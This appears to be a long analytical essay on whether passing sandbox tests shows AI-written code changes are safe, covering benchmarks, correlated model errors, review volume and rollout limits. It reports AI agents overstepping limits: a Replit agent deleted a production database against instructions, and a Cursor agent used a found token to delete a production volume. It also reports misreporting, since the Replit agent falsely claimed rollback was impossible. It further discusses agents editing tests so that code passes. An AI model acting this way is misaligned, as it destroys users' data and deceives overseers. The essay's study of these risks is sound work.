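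Poor work can pass tests even when the agent never sees them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and its grading tests are hidden from the agent. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for that strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

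Maintainers refused half of the passing changes, but some of their objections were to style. Only the changes that broke other code or failed to fix the issue bear on harm in production. The agents also had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to a reviewer as a human author would, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study is good evidence that a change can pass tests and still be unacceptable, but weak evidence about how many passing changes would do damage.

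### When the author also writes the tests

An AI tool that writes a change often writes its tests too. Suppose the online shop stores prices in pence and the agent assumes they are in pounds. It writes a page that displays the stored number with a pound sign, then writes a test with an invented order stored as 20 and checks that the page shows £20. The test passes. In production, a £20 order is stored as 2,000, so the page tells the customer they spent £2,000.

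A test written by somebody else would have passed only if that person had made the same mistake. Suppose 4% of tasks lead to this kind of misreading, and a separate tester repeats it a quarter of the time. Then 1% of tasks end with a wrong change and a passing test, compared with nearly 4% when one author writes both. A separate tester doesn't eliminate the problem, because an ambiguous instruction can mislead two people in the same way.

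*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) provides the most detailed data so far. It follows the development of a 21,000-line tool for analysing Apple software, for which Claude models wrote all of the code and all 1,467 tests. Studies of finished code miss mistakes fixed before the code is committed, so Leith searched the session transcripts for tests that failed and later passed. The tests caught a real error on 15 of the 105 occasions when Claude wrote code (14.3%). With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 22%.

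Of the 15 errors, four were in the program itself and eight were in newly written tests. In the other three, Claude had changed the code correctly but had not updated an older test to match. So when a test failed, the right fix was usually to edit the test, which makes it impractical to forbid agents from editing tests. But if the program is wrong and the agent changes the test instead, the test passes and the error remains.

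Those 15 errors all came to light because the code and the tests disagreed. If Claude had put the same misreading into both, as with the pence and pounds, Leith would have counted the occasion as clean. The other 90 occasions may therefore include such mistakes, and the study doesn't show how many. It also has no comparable figure for humans, because nobody records the mistakes that people fix before saving their work.

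Some of the same transcripts count in the AI's favor. Claude sometimes broke its own code on purpose, confirmed that the test failed, and put the code back. This guards against tests that can never fail, though not against tests that check for the wrong thing. The project also had checks that the AI had not invented, such as comparing the tool's output with a reference program's, or passing it to an outside compiler that rejects invalid files. These checks would catch a misreading shared by the code and its tests. The strongest evidence against the worry would be a trial in which people planted misreadings in task descriptions and an AI's own tests exposed them about as often as a colleague's tests did.

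### Errors that a program hides

Some programs continue after an error without recording anything useful. If the shop's page fails to load a customer's orders and shows an empty list instead, a check that the page loads will pass. The canary may look healthy too, because engineers usually watch for errors and slow responses, and an empty list produces neither.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, argues that AI-written code hides failures more often than human-written code. The proposed cause is that human raters penalize crashes more than doubtful results during training, so models may learn to write code that avoids crashing. In one of the paper's examples, a function tries to save a record, catches the failure, and reports "ok" anyway.

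To test the idea, Parris wrote a scanner for 15 such patterns, 13 of which it checks automatically, and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 files from human authors, matched by programming language and size. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was 2.3 in Python, 1.9 in JavaScript and 1.4 in TypeScript. The largest gap was in code that suppresses errors, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human files. The two groups were level on several other patterns, and human authors did worse at supervising background tasks.

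The uneven result is somewhat reassuring about the method, since a scanner biased against AI style would probably have found more of everything it looked for in the AI files. But one person devised the hypothesis, the scanner and the comparison. The comparison did not match files by type of software, and some suppressed errors are deliberate and harmless. An earlier trial with 300 files in each group found a ratio of only 1.3, with almost no difference in Python. The evidence that training causes the pattern is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. Parris lists the obvious test, comparing a model before and after training on human feedback, as future work.

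A ratio of 1.8 would also have only a small effect on the chance of harm after a pass. In the shop's sandbox, that chance could not fall below 2.6% when 10% of harmful changes caused failures that no check detected. If AI authorship raised that 10% to 18% and changed nothing else, the minimum would rise to 3.0%. Yuan and colleagues found that people were also writing such code long before AI coding tools arrived.

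Engineers can test for this fairly directly by making the database refuse a request in the sandbox and checking that the program reports the problem. Asking another AI model to look for hidden errors may work less well. In a small trial, Parris gave three files to a language model and compared its verdicts with the scanner's. On two of the files, the model cleared all 15 checks that the scanner had failed, and on the third it cleared two of seven. The trial covered only one model and one company's code, and the scanner isn't always right, but the results suggest keeping some checks that don't depend on a model's judgement.

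### Source code without the running system

An AI model works from the text it is given, which is mostly source code. That text usually leaves out production details such as the size of a table, the traffic on a Monday morning and the odd behaviour of a supplier's service. If the sandbox lacks these details too, harmful changes that an agent makes because it lacks them will pass.

Direct evidence for this is thin. Leith checked thousands of statements that Claude made during the project and found that it was right 94% of the time when it reported a single fact, such as how many tests had passed, but 89% of the time when it explained the cause of a problem. Claude once said that four functions were called millions of times, though its own count half a minute earlier had shown about 297,000 calls to the busiest one. It also proposed raising a limit so the tool would recover more data, but when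 the user asked for a trial, two higher settings recovered nothing extra. Both were mistakes about how a program behaves when it runs, and both could be checked by measurement. People also misdiagnose faults, and the study doesn't compare them with Claude.

The effect may be modest for program code, because in the sample that Yuan and colleagues studied, a unit test could reproduce most failures and hardly any needed large scale. It could be larger for configuration and infrastructure, where the right value for a setting such as a connection limit depends on production and can't be found in the source code. Teams can give an agent read-only access to production measurements. If agents with that access caused no fewer outages than agents without it, missing knowledge of production would not be the problem.

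### More harmful, or harder to catch

Research reviews don't settle whether AI-written code is worse in general. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 126 studies and found that bugs are widespread, most often causing code to do the wrong thing or crash. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, found both improvements and risks across 24 studies, depending on the instructions, the model and the developer's skill.

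In the largest count, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues ran automatic code checkers before and after 302,600 AI-written changes in more than 6,000 public projects. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of changes introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems they tracked remained in the latest version. But 89.3% of the problems were code smells, meaning patterns that make code harder to maintain without making it wrong, and the study did not include human-written changes for comparison. One of the real faults was in librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, where GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The fault stayed in the project for three weeks, although any test that ran the line would have exposed it.

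Long projects show the difference between *q* and *m* more clearly. In *SWE-CI* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba gave agents an old version of a real project to develop towards a later one over up to 20 rounds. The 100 tasks covered an average of 233 days of project history. One agent read the failing tests and wrote requirements, and another edited the code to meet them. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test, and only two Claude Opus models managed more than half. If a task took all 20 rounds and each round was equally risky, getting through a quarter of tasks without a break would mean a 7% chance of breaking something per round, and getting through half would mean 3.4%.

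Chen and colleagues counted only breaks that an existing test revealed, so a sandbox that runs the full suite would stop every one of them. Their figures measure how often agents write harmful changes, and that rate is probably falling, because newer models from the same company always scored higher than older ones.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) supports a more favorable view of a pass. It compares agents' work on the same later tasks when they start from code left by human developers and from code left by an agent. When the agent's code had passed the earlier tests, the next agent did no measurably worse with it. Most of the extra difficulty came from tests that an agent had broken and that later agents almost never repaired, and the damage built up over successive changes. For future maintenance, a pass on an AI-written change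 seems to mean roughly what it means on a human one, as long as nobody approves a change that fails. The study measured how well later agents did their work, not whether the live system failed.

Figures from industry are larger and harder to interpret. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, reported in 2025 that its reviewer raised 10.8 issues per pull request across 320 with signs of AI use, and 6.5 across 150 without. CodeRabbit counted the issues with its own product, it gains if buyers worry about AI-written code, and people who use AI don't always leave signs of it. The count also describes changes before approval, so it is better evidence about *q* than about *m*.

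Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed data from more than 10,000 developers and found 9% more bugs per developer on teams that used AI heavily. Those teams also merged nearly twice as many pull requests, so bugs per pull request may have fallen by almost half. Teams that adopt AI early may also differ from others in skill, the age of their code, or how carefully they record bugs.

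DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, comes closest to measuring harm in production. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, which reflects how often releases fail and need repair. The 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that AI adoption now went with faster delivery but still with lower stability. This finding is a little more credible because it runs against the commercial interest of Google, which sells AI coding tools. But DORA relies on what people say about their own teams, and its estimates can't separate worse changes from larger ones. An approver would expect stability to fall if AI had raised *q* or *m*, or if teams had begun to check less.

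### Changes unlike any the sandbox has screened

Novelty is a separate question from authorship. An AI agent may make a routine change, such as correcting a label, and a person may make a novel one, such as moving the shop's payments to a new database. The sandbox's record of catching faults covers label changes but may include nothing like the database move.

Suppose 5% of all changes are harmful, and the sandbox misses 20% of harmful changes when they are familiar and 60% when they are novel. If 100 of every 1,000 changes are novel, 9 familiar and 3 novel harmful changes pass. If 400 are novel, 6 familiar and 12 novel harmful changes pass. The total rises from 12 to 18, even though the author is no more careless and the sandbox is the same. AI could cause a shift like this because it makes ambitious work faster. Rewriting a large program in another language used to be so slow that few teams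 tried it, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that a rewrite estimated at nine months could take more than two years.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release Claude model to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days and added more than a million lines. He thinks a small team would have needed a year.

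Nobody could read a change of that size properly, so Sumner relied on a test suite with a million assertions and on AI reviewers. Before the main run, he and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. Then one instance of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for faults, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. The reviewers did not see the translator's reasoning, so that reasoning could not influence them. In one case they found that the new code, which had compiled without errors, released a block of memory while a library was still using it. The library would then have released it a second time, which can crash a program.

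The tests were unusually good evidence for a change this novel. The suite already existed for the Zig version, and because it was written in TypeScript, it could run unaltered against the Rust one. The translating agents therefore hadn't written the tests they had to pass, and the old program's behavior served as the reference wherever a test was missing. Sumner also kept the structure of the old code, so the port was new in its language and size, but its intended behavior was the same. A million assertions about a new product, written by the agents that had built it, would be much weaker evidence.

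Still, getting every test to pass was one of the agents' explicit goals, which created a risk that they would satisfy the tests without making the code correct. The test suite also had known gaps. Sumner lists more than a dozen faults in one earlier release, mostly crashes and memory leaks, that reached users even though Bun ran its tests with a memory checker on every change and fed random inputs to the program around the clock. Several appeared only when a user's own code ran at particular points during another operation. The Rust compiler rejects many such faults, independently of the tests and the model. It can't do so in sections that programmers mark as unsafe, and Sumner planned to reduce the number of those sections only after releasing the new version.

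The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reported that Bun 1.4.0 fixed 128 bugs and was available as a canary release, a preview that users choose to install. But on 19 July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the Rust port was already running in production on millions of devices.

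If the switch was as uneventful as that suggests, it is strong evidence against frequent faults in the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but much weaker evidence about the rest. Claude Code has its own operational profile, and someone who uses Bun to serve a busy website, install packages or process style sheets will run code that Claude Code may never use. A few weeks is also a short time for a latent defect to appear, since Microsoft's took more than three months to meet the conditions that triggered it. The owner of a busy website might reasonably have waited for other websites to switch first.

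A new model also makes routine work slightly novel, because the old model's record belongs to a different author. Suppose a team approves 100 AI-written changes a month and changes models every three months. Each model then leaves a record of 300 changes, and even if none fails, the rule of three can't put the chance of harm below 1%. Starting from nothing each time is probably too strict, since newer models usually do better, though there are exceptions, such as the two reviewing agents that got worse at Intercom. Until the new model has a record, it makes sense to keep using hidden tests and to give its changes longer canaries.

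### When the agent can reach production

A sandbox result covers only changes tried in the sandbox. It doesn't cover actions an agent takes directly on the live system, such as when Amazon's Kiro deleted an environment.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people create software by describing it. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it ran commands that deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data. He also complained that the agent had misreported a test result. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. Before that, the agent had no sandbox separate from the production records, so the deletion had not passed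 a sandbox test.

A second deletion, in April 2026, began in a sandbox. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, wrote that a Cursor agent using a Claude model met a credentials problem while working in staging and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, and the token's permissions were not limited to staging. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and the provider kept the volume's backups with it.

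A thorough test suite would not have helped Crane, because the agent was not submitting a change for approval. An instruction to leave production alone is also weak protection, as Lemkin discovered. An account without the power to delete production data, and backups that the same account couldn't erase, would have stopped both deletions. A team can test whether its sandbox is isolated by having someone try to read a harmless production record from inside the agent's workspace, using every token and password the agent could find there. If the attempt succeeds, the workspace is not isolated, however many checks the agent's changes pass.

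Intercom's pre-production environment connects to real databases, so a faulty change could delete real records while the checks are still running. Read-only access, or a recent copy of the data with personal details removed, keeps the tests mostly realistic without that risk.

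## Change volume and shared mistakes across many systems

AI can cause more outages just by letting teams release more changes. If 5% of changes are harmful and the sandbox misses 20% of those, 1.0% of the changes that pass are harmful. A team that releases 200 passing changes a week then puts about two harmful ones into production, and a team that releases 2,000 puts in about twenty.

To get back to two harmful releases a week, the team would have to cut its miss rate from 20% to about 2%. Rerunning the tests won't achieve that, because the sandbox still couldn't reveal about 15% of harmful changes. Even a good, affordable sandbox would probably fail to reveal 5% to 10%, which means five to ten harmful releases a week. The team would also need authors that write fewer harmful changes. With a miss rate of 5%, halving the share of harmful changes would leave between two and three harmful releases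 a week.

Twenty harmful changes a week are also more than ten times as hard to handle as two, because the incidents overlap more often. If each incident keeps engineers busy for four hours and incidents start at random times, the chance that a new one starts while another is under way is about 5% with two a week and 38% with twenty. At twenty a week, engineers will often be looking for two causes at once.

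Staged rollouts are the best way to limit the total damage as the number of changes grows. Twenty harmful changes that each reach 1% of users do a tenth of the damage of two that reach everybody. But this holds only for faults that the canary reveals, and canary results are harder to interpret when there are many changes.

### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Suppose one AI agent working on the online shop renames the database column "surname" to "family_name" and updates all the code that uses it, while another agent adds a page that reads "surname". Both changes pass because each agent tested its change without the other's. Once both are in production, the new page fails.

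The number of pairs that could clash in this way grows much faster than the number of changes. If *n* changes are under test or only partly released at the same time, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five changes form 10 pairs, and fifty form 1,225.

*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) reports how often such clashes happened over nine months of changes to Uber's Android and iOS apps. Changes were potentially conflicting if they touched the same logical parts of the code. A real conflict meant that the earlier changes worked together and the newest worked by itself, but the combination failed to build or failed a test. The chance of a real conflict was 5% with two concurrent, potentially conflicting changes and 40% with sixteen.

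The 40% is the chance that the sixteenth change conflicts with at least one of the previous fifteen, so it covers 15 pairs, not all 120. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of conflict, the figure would be 54%. Real conflicts therefore grew a little more slowly than they would have if pairs conflicted independently, but they were still common. The data are from mobile apps in the years before AI agents and exclude conflicts that Uber's tests could not detect.

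AI agents may reduce breakages caused by working from an outdated copy of the code. Uber found that a change based on a copy between one and ten hours old had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the main version. A change that an agent finishes in twenty minutes is based on a newer copy than one that takes a person two days, but this advantage disappears if the agent's change then waits two days for approval.

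Engineers can also test changes in combination before merging them. The simplest method is a single queue, in which each change is tested on top of everything ahead of it. With 1,000 changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that the last one would wait more than 20 days. Testing in batches is faster unless a change fails, and if 2% of changes fail, a batch of 50 has only a 36% chance of passing.

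While change A is running its tests, Uber's system, SubmitQueue, tests change B both with A and without it, so B's result is ready whether or not A passes. Covering every possibility takes 7 builds for three changes and 1,023 for ten, so SubmitQueue predicts which builds it will need and runs only those. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the system still used to waste computing by abandoning between 40% and 65% of its builds partway through. Later improvements reduced the computing it used by about 53%. A company that expects ten times as many changes should budget for this kind of testing, because passing tests in isolation is weaker evidence that a change is safe when more changes are pending.

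Testing changes together in a sandbox still misses problems that the sandbox can't reproduce. Before Uber launched a new version of its rider app, engineers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed testing individually, but together they made the app much slower, and engineers spent several hours finding the ones responsible. They bisected the changes, testing the version from halfway through the list, then halfway through the suspect half, and so on. Bisecting 256 changes takes only eight rounds if one change is to blame. It works badly if thirty changes each add a small delay, because every round shows part of the slowdown and none isolates the cause.

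Canaries have the same difficulty. A canary on a busy service needs about 50 minutes to reveal a fault that strikes one request in 10,000. If a team releases its changes evenly over a 40-hour week, the canaries overlap like this:

| Changes released per week | Canaries running at once | Pairs of changes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 42 | 861 |

If all 42 changes go to the same canary servers, a rise in errors could come from any of them, or from two of them together. If each gets its own 1% of servers, 42% of production is running a change under test, and fewer servers remain on the old version for comparison. If the team puts ten changes into each release, about one release in ten would contain a harmful change, and rolling it back would also remove nine good changes.

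### More code, thinner review

A tenfold rise is an assumption, and the measured increases are smaller. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level.

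The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting work into smaller pieces. After accounting for factors that affected all developers in the same months, He and colleagues attribute a rise of only about 1.46 times to AI itself. The total matters more to an approver than its cause, because the sandbox and the reviewers have to handle all the changes.

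The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because total volume also grew, the company was merging or closing roughly nine times as many pull requests that no colleague had reviewed. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, but people still commented on more pull requests than before because of the higher volume.

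Despite all this, merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and a team that wants the sandbox and AI reviewers to decide can fairly cite it. If human review had been stopping many harmful changes, the company would probably have seen more reverts after cutting back on it.

But if the revert rate stays flat while the number of changes grows, there are more reverts. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. A flat or falling rate can also hide a shift toward easier changes. If 20 of 1,000 changes needed reverting before AI, and AI adds 2,000 easier changes of which 20 need reverting, the rate falls from 2% to 1.3% while the number of reverts doubles. He and colleagues found that most of the added work was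 not routine, which makes such a shift less likely at their company, but they warn that people may have given AI the safer tasks.

The more serious limit is that the revert rate misses latent defects, and much of the growth in AI-written pull requests came in the last few months of the study. The study has no data on outages. A company with outage data could compare changes from the same month with and without a human reviewer by counting the incidents traced to each group over the next year.

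Other studies disagree about whether review is declining. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though somebody may have read them without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in its sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones.

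Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who had examined the change was the developer who had assigned the agent the task. Counting this as independent review would make oversight look healthy, but an approver shouldn't count it, since the developer may share the agent's misunderstanding.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that review rates depend more on the volume each person submits than on AI authorship. It covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The typical review rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For the people it calls fleet operators (the name usually means developers who direct many agents at once), the rate fell from about 50% in early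 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses public GitHub data and records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers to measure how much of the extra work reaches users. It compares each developer with a similar one from a year earlier. After adopting successive generations of AI tools, up to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. The paper also found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

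They attribute the gap to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing and launching. This is partly reassuring, because production may receive far fewer extra changes than one would expect from the writing figures. But it also means that slow human steps have been limiting the volume of changes. A team that lets an AI reviewer and a sandbox approve changes removes part of that limit, and its volume in production could then rise nearly as fast as its volume of code.

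The number of changes reaching production can grow faster than the number of releases. If commits grow to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times, each release contains roughly twice as many commits. If each change has a 1% chance of causing harm, a release with two changes instead of one has about a 2% chance of failing. Larger releases could explain part of the fall in delivery stability that DORA measured. Demirer and colleagues don't cover software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, so the ratio of commits to releases could be quite different there.

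### One mistake in a thousand systems

Failures become more frequent as the number of changes grows. Shared mistakes can make more systems fail at once, so the worst week can get much worse even if the average number of failures stays the same.

Suppose a company or an industry has 1,000 systems, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given week. On average, one fails each week. If the systems fail independently, none fail in about 37% of weeks, and ten or more fail in about one week in ten million. If they fail only through a shared mistake that affects all of them at once, none fail in 999 weeks out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail in the remaining week.

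Most real cases lie in between. The table splits each system's 0.1% into a part specific to that system and a part that comes from a mistake all the systems share.

| Share of the risk that comes from the shared mistake | Expected failures per week | Chance of ten or more in one week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

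Even if only 1% of the risk comes from the shared mistake, a mass failure is about a hundred times more likely than with independent systems. An approver who judges each system separately will miss this difference, because the figure is 0.1% in every row.

Many systems failing at once is worse than the same number of failures spread over twenty years. A hospital with a broken booking system can send patients to another hospital, but not if both have the same fault on the same morning. There may not be enough engineers to repair every system at the same time. The CrowdStrike and Google outages showed that a single faulty file or policy can disrupt many systems. AI can also cause widespread failures without a shared update, because it can make the same mistake in many separate systems.

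Suppose an AI tool adds code for handling failed payments to 1,000 web shops, and in every shop the code retries immediately, up to five times. Every shop's sandbox uses a stand-in for the card processor that always responds promptly, so all 1,000 changes pass. One day the real processor slows down, every shop starts sending repeated requests, and the extra load makes it fail.

The 1,000 passes are strong evidence about faults peculiar to one shop, such as a wrong address in its settings, but no evidence about the retries. An approver who thought there was a 2% chance that the code would fail when the processor slowed should still think so after a thousand passes, because the code would pass in these sandboxes whether or not it had the flaw. If each sandbox instead had a 40% chance, independent of the others, of including a slow processor, ten passes would reduce the 2% to about 0.01%.

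A long clean record can mislead in the same way. If 1,000 systems run for a year without a failure, that is 52,000 system-weeks, and the rule of three gives a failure rate below about 0.006% a week for each system. But if all failures would come from one shared mistake, there have been only 52 trials, and the bound is nearly 6% a week. In the example where all the risk is shared, the chance of a clean first year is 95%.

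The conditions for shared mistakes already exist. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. An earlier version of the paper found that a small number of agents accounted for most of the adoption.

Software had shared faults long before AI, because thousands of programs use the same libraries. But a library has a name and a version number, so when somebody finds a fault in it, engineers can look up which systems use it and install the same fix on all of them. If an AI tool has written the same faulty code separately into 1,000 systems, with slight variations, engineers have no list of affected systems and must repair each one individually. For code that many systems need, it may be safer to have the AI call a well-tested library than write a new version every time.

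### Whether separate authors make separate mistakes

The obvious remedy is to have different authors, or different models, do the same work and check each other. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software reliable this way through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a vote decides the output. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a given pair of versions fails together on one input in a million.

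Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Each got a different set of tests, because a single set could have filtered out faults that the versions shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

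Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately. In a conclusion that the engineer Ganssle quotes on his blog, they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Advocates of the method attacked the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the experiment.

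For an approver, the 200 tests are as interesting as the vote. All 27 programs had passed, and 21 of them still contained faults.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent tools and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed on the million inputs and 21 failed at least once. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

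Most of the shared failures came from the step where the program decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary and can be enormous if the points lie nearly in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several companies' agents. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

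Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. This is a worthwhile improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the million inputs. The experiment used only one specification, which contains an unusual amount of geometry, and its models may have learned from much of the same text.

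Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, removed programs that failed a few basic tests, and compared which of the remaining tests each program failed. In 65.9% of pairs, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure was 71.8%.

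Nogueira and colleagues also found that voting among five versions raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the versions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the model's instructions made almost no difference, so it is a poor substitute for using another model. The problems came from programming contests, and several of the models were old or small by 2026 standards.

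It is unclear whether models' mistakes will become more or less alike as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the reverse. They compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed in their errors more often. The two studies measure different things, and code is closer to an approver's problem than multiple-choice questions are. But it would be unwise to assume that newer models' mistakes will become less alike.

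*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, so errors would correlate even among forecasters with nothing in common.

### Spacing, mixing and limiting reach

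Using one model to write changes and another to check them is the cheapest of the available remedies, and the evidence supports it as a partial fix. Suppose 4% of an AI's changes contain a misreading and an independent checker would miss a fifth of these, leaving undetected misreadings in 0.8% of changes. If shared mistakes reduce the benefit of checking as much as they reduced the benefit of voting in Nogueira and colleagues' study, that figure would be about 2.6% with a different model as checker and about 3.1% with the same model. Voting and reviewing are different tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that a second model is worth having, but that an approver who multiplies the two error rates will greatly underestimate how many misreadings remain.

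The choice of second model also matters. Kim and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers were too generous to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. A team can measure this by planting the same kinds of fault in the writing model's code and in other code, then comparing how many the checker finds in each. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that two checkers fail independently at the failure rates critical systems need. By the rule of three, showing that two checkers fail together less than once in a million trials takes three million trials without a joint failure.

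A second remedy is to space the steps of a staged rollout further apart, but this works worst against triggers that make systems fail together. If a trigger strikes each system separately, about once every 30 days, and 50 systems receive the change, at least one will almost certainly fail within a week. If the trigger is common to all systems, such as a slow day at the card processor, and is equally frequent, the chance of seeing it within a week is only 21%, however many systems have the change. The team would have to wait 90 days for a 95% chance.

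Waiting between release steps also causes more problems as the number of changes grows. If a team makes 2,000 changes a week and holds each for a week between steps, it always has at least 2,000 partly released changes, which can clash with one another. Security fixes can't wait, since attackers may exploit the weakness in the meantime. So it makes sense to reserve long waits for changes that will reach many systems and don't fix anything urgent.

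The third remedy is to limit how many systems one change may reach at once. With a limit of 50 systems a day, a change needs 20 days to reach all 1,000, and a fault that appears within a day takes down 50 systems. Unlike a second model or a better sandbox, the limit doesn't require anybody to guess what the mistake will be. It doesn't stop a latent defect from spreading to every system before something triggers it. To guard against that, the team would have to keep some systems permanently on the old version, or on code from a different author, and pay to maintain both.

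A limit like this has to define what counts as one change. An AI agent asked to improve payment handling across a company may submit 1,000 separate pull requests of fifteen lines each. Each one is small, passes its own sandbox and affects a single system, so a rule about the size or reach of a pull request stops none of them. The limit should count all changes from the same task or instructions as one, even if the code differs slightly between systems. If the team also records which model and instructions produced each change, engineers can find the other 999 when the first one fails.

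## Whether AI can make sandboxes more realistic or test more widely

A sandbox can miss a harmful change because it can't reproduce the conditions that trigger the harm, as when the shop's staging database is too small to slow the query down. A more realistic sandbox would help in that case. A sandbox can also miss a harmful change because nobody wrote the right test, and wider testing would help with that. For example, Cloudflare's engineers could have exposed their faulty deletion task in an ordinary sandbox with two prefixes.

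Suppose a sandbox misses 60 of every 100 harmful changes, 30 because it lacks something that production has and 30 because nobody wrote the right test. Writing every useful test would cut the miss rate to 30%, and only a more realistic sandbox could reduce it further. But realism alone may achieve little. For example, a simulated card processor that can respond slowly won't expose problems with slow responses until a test makes it respond slowly.

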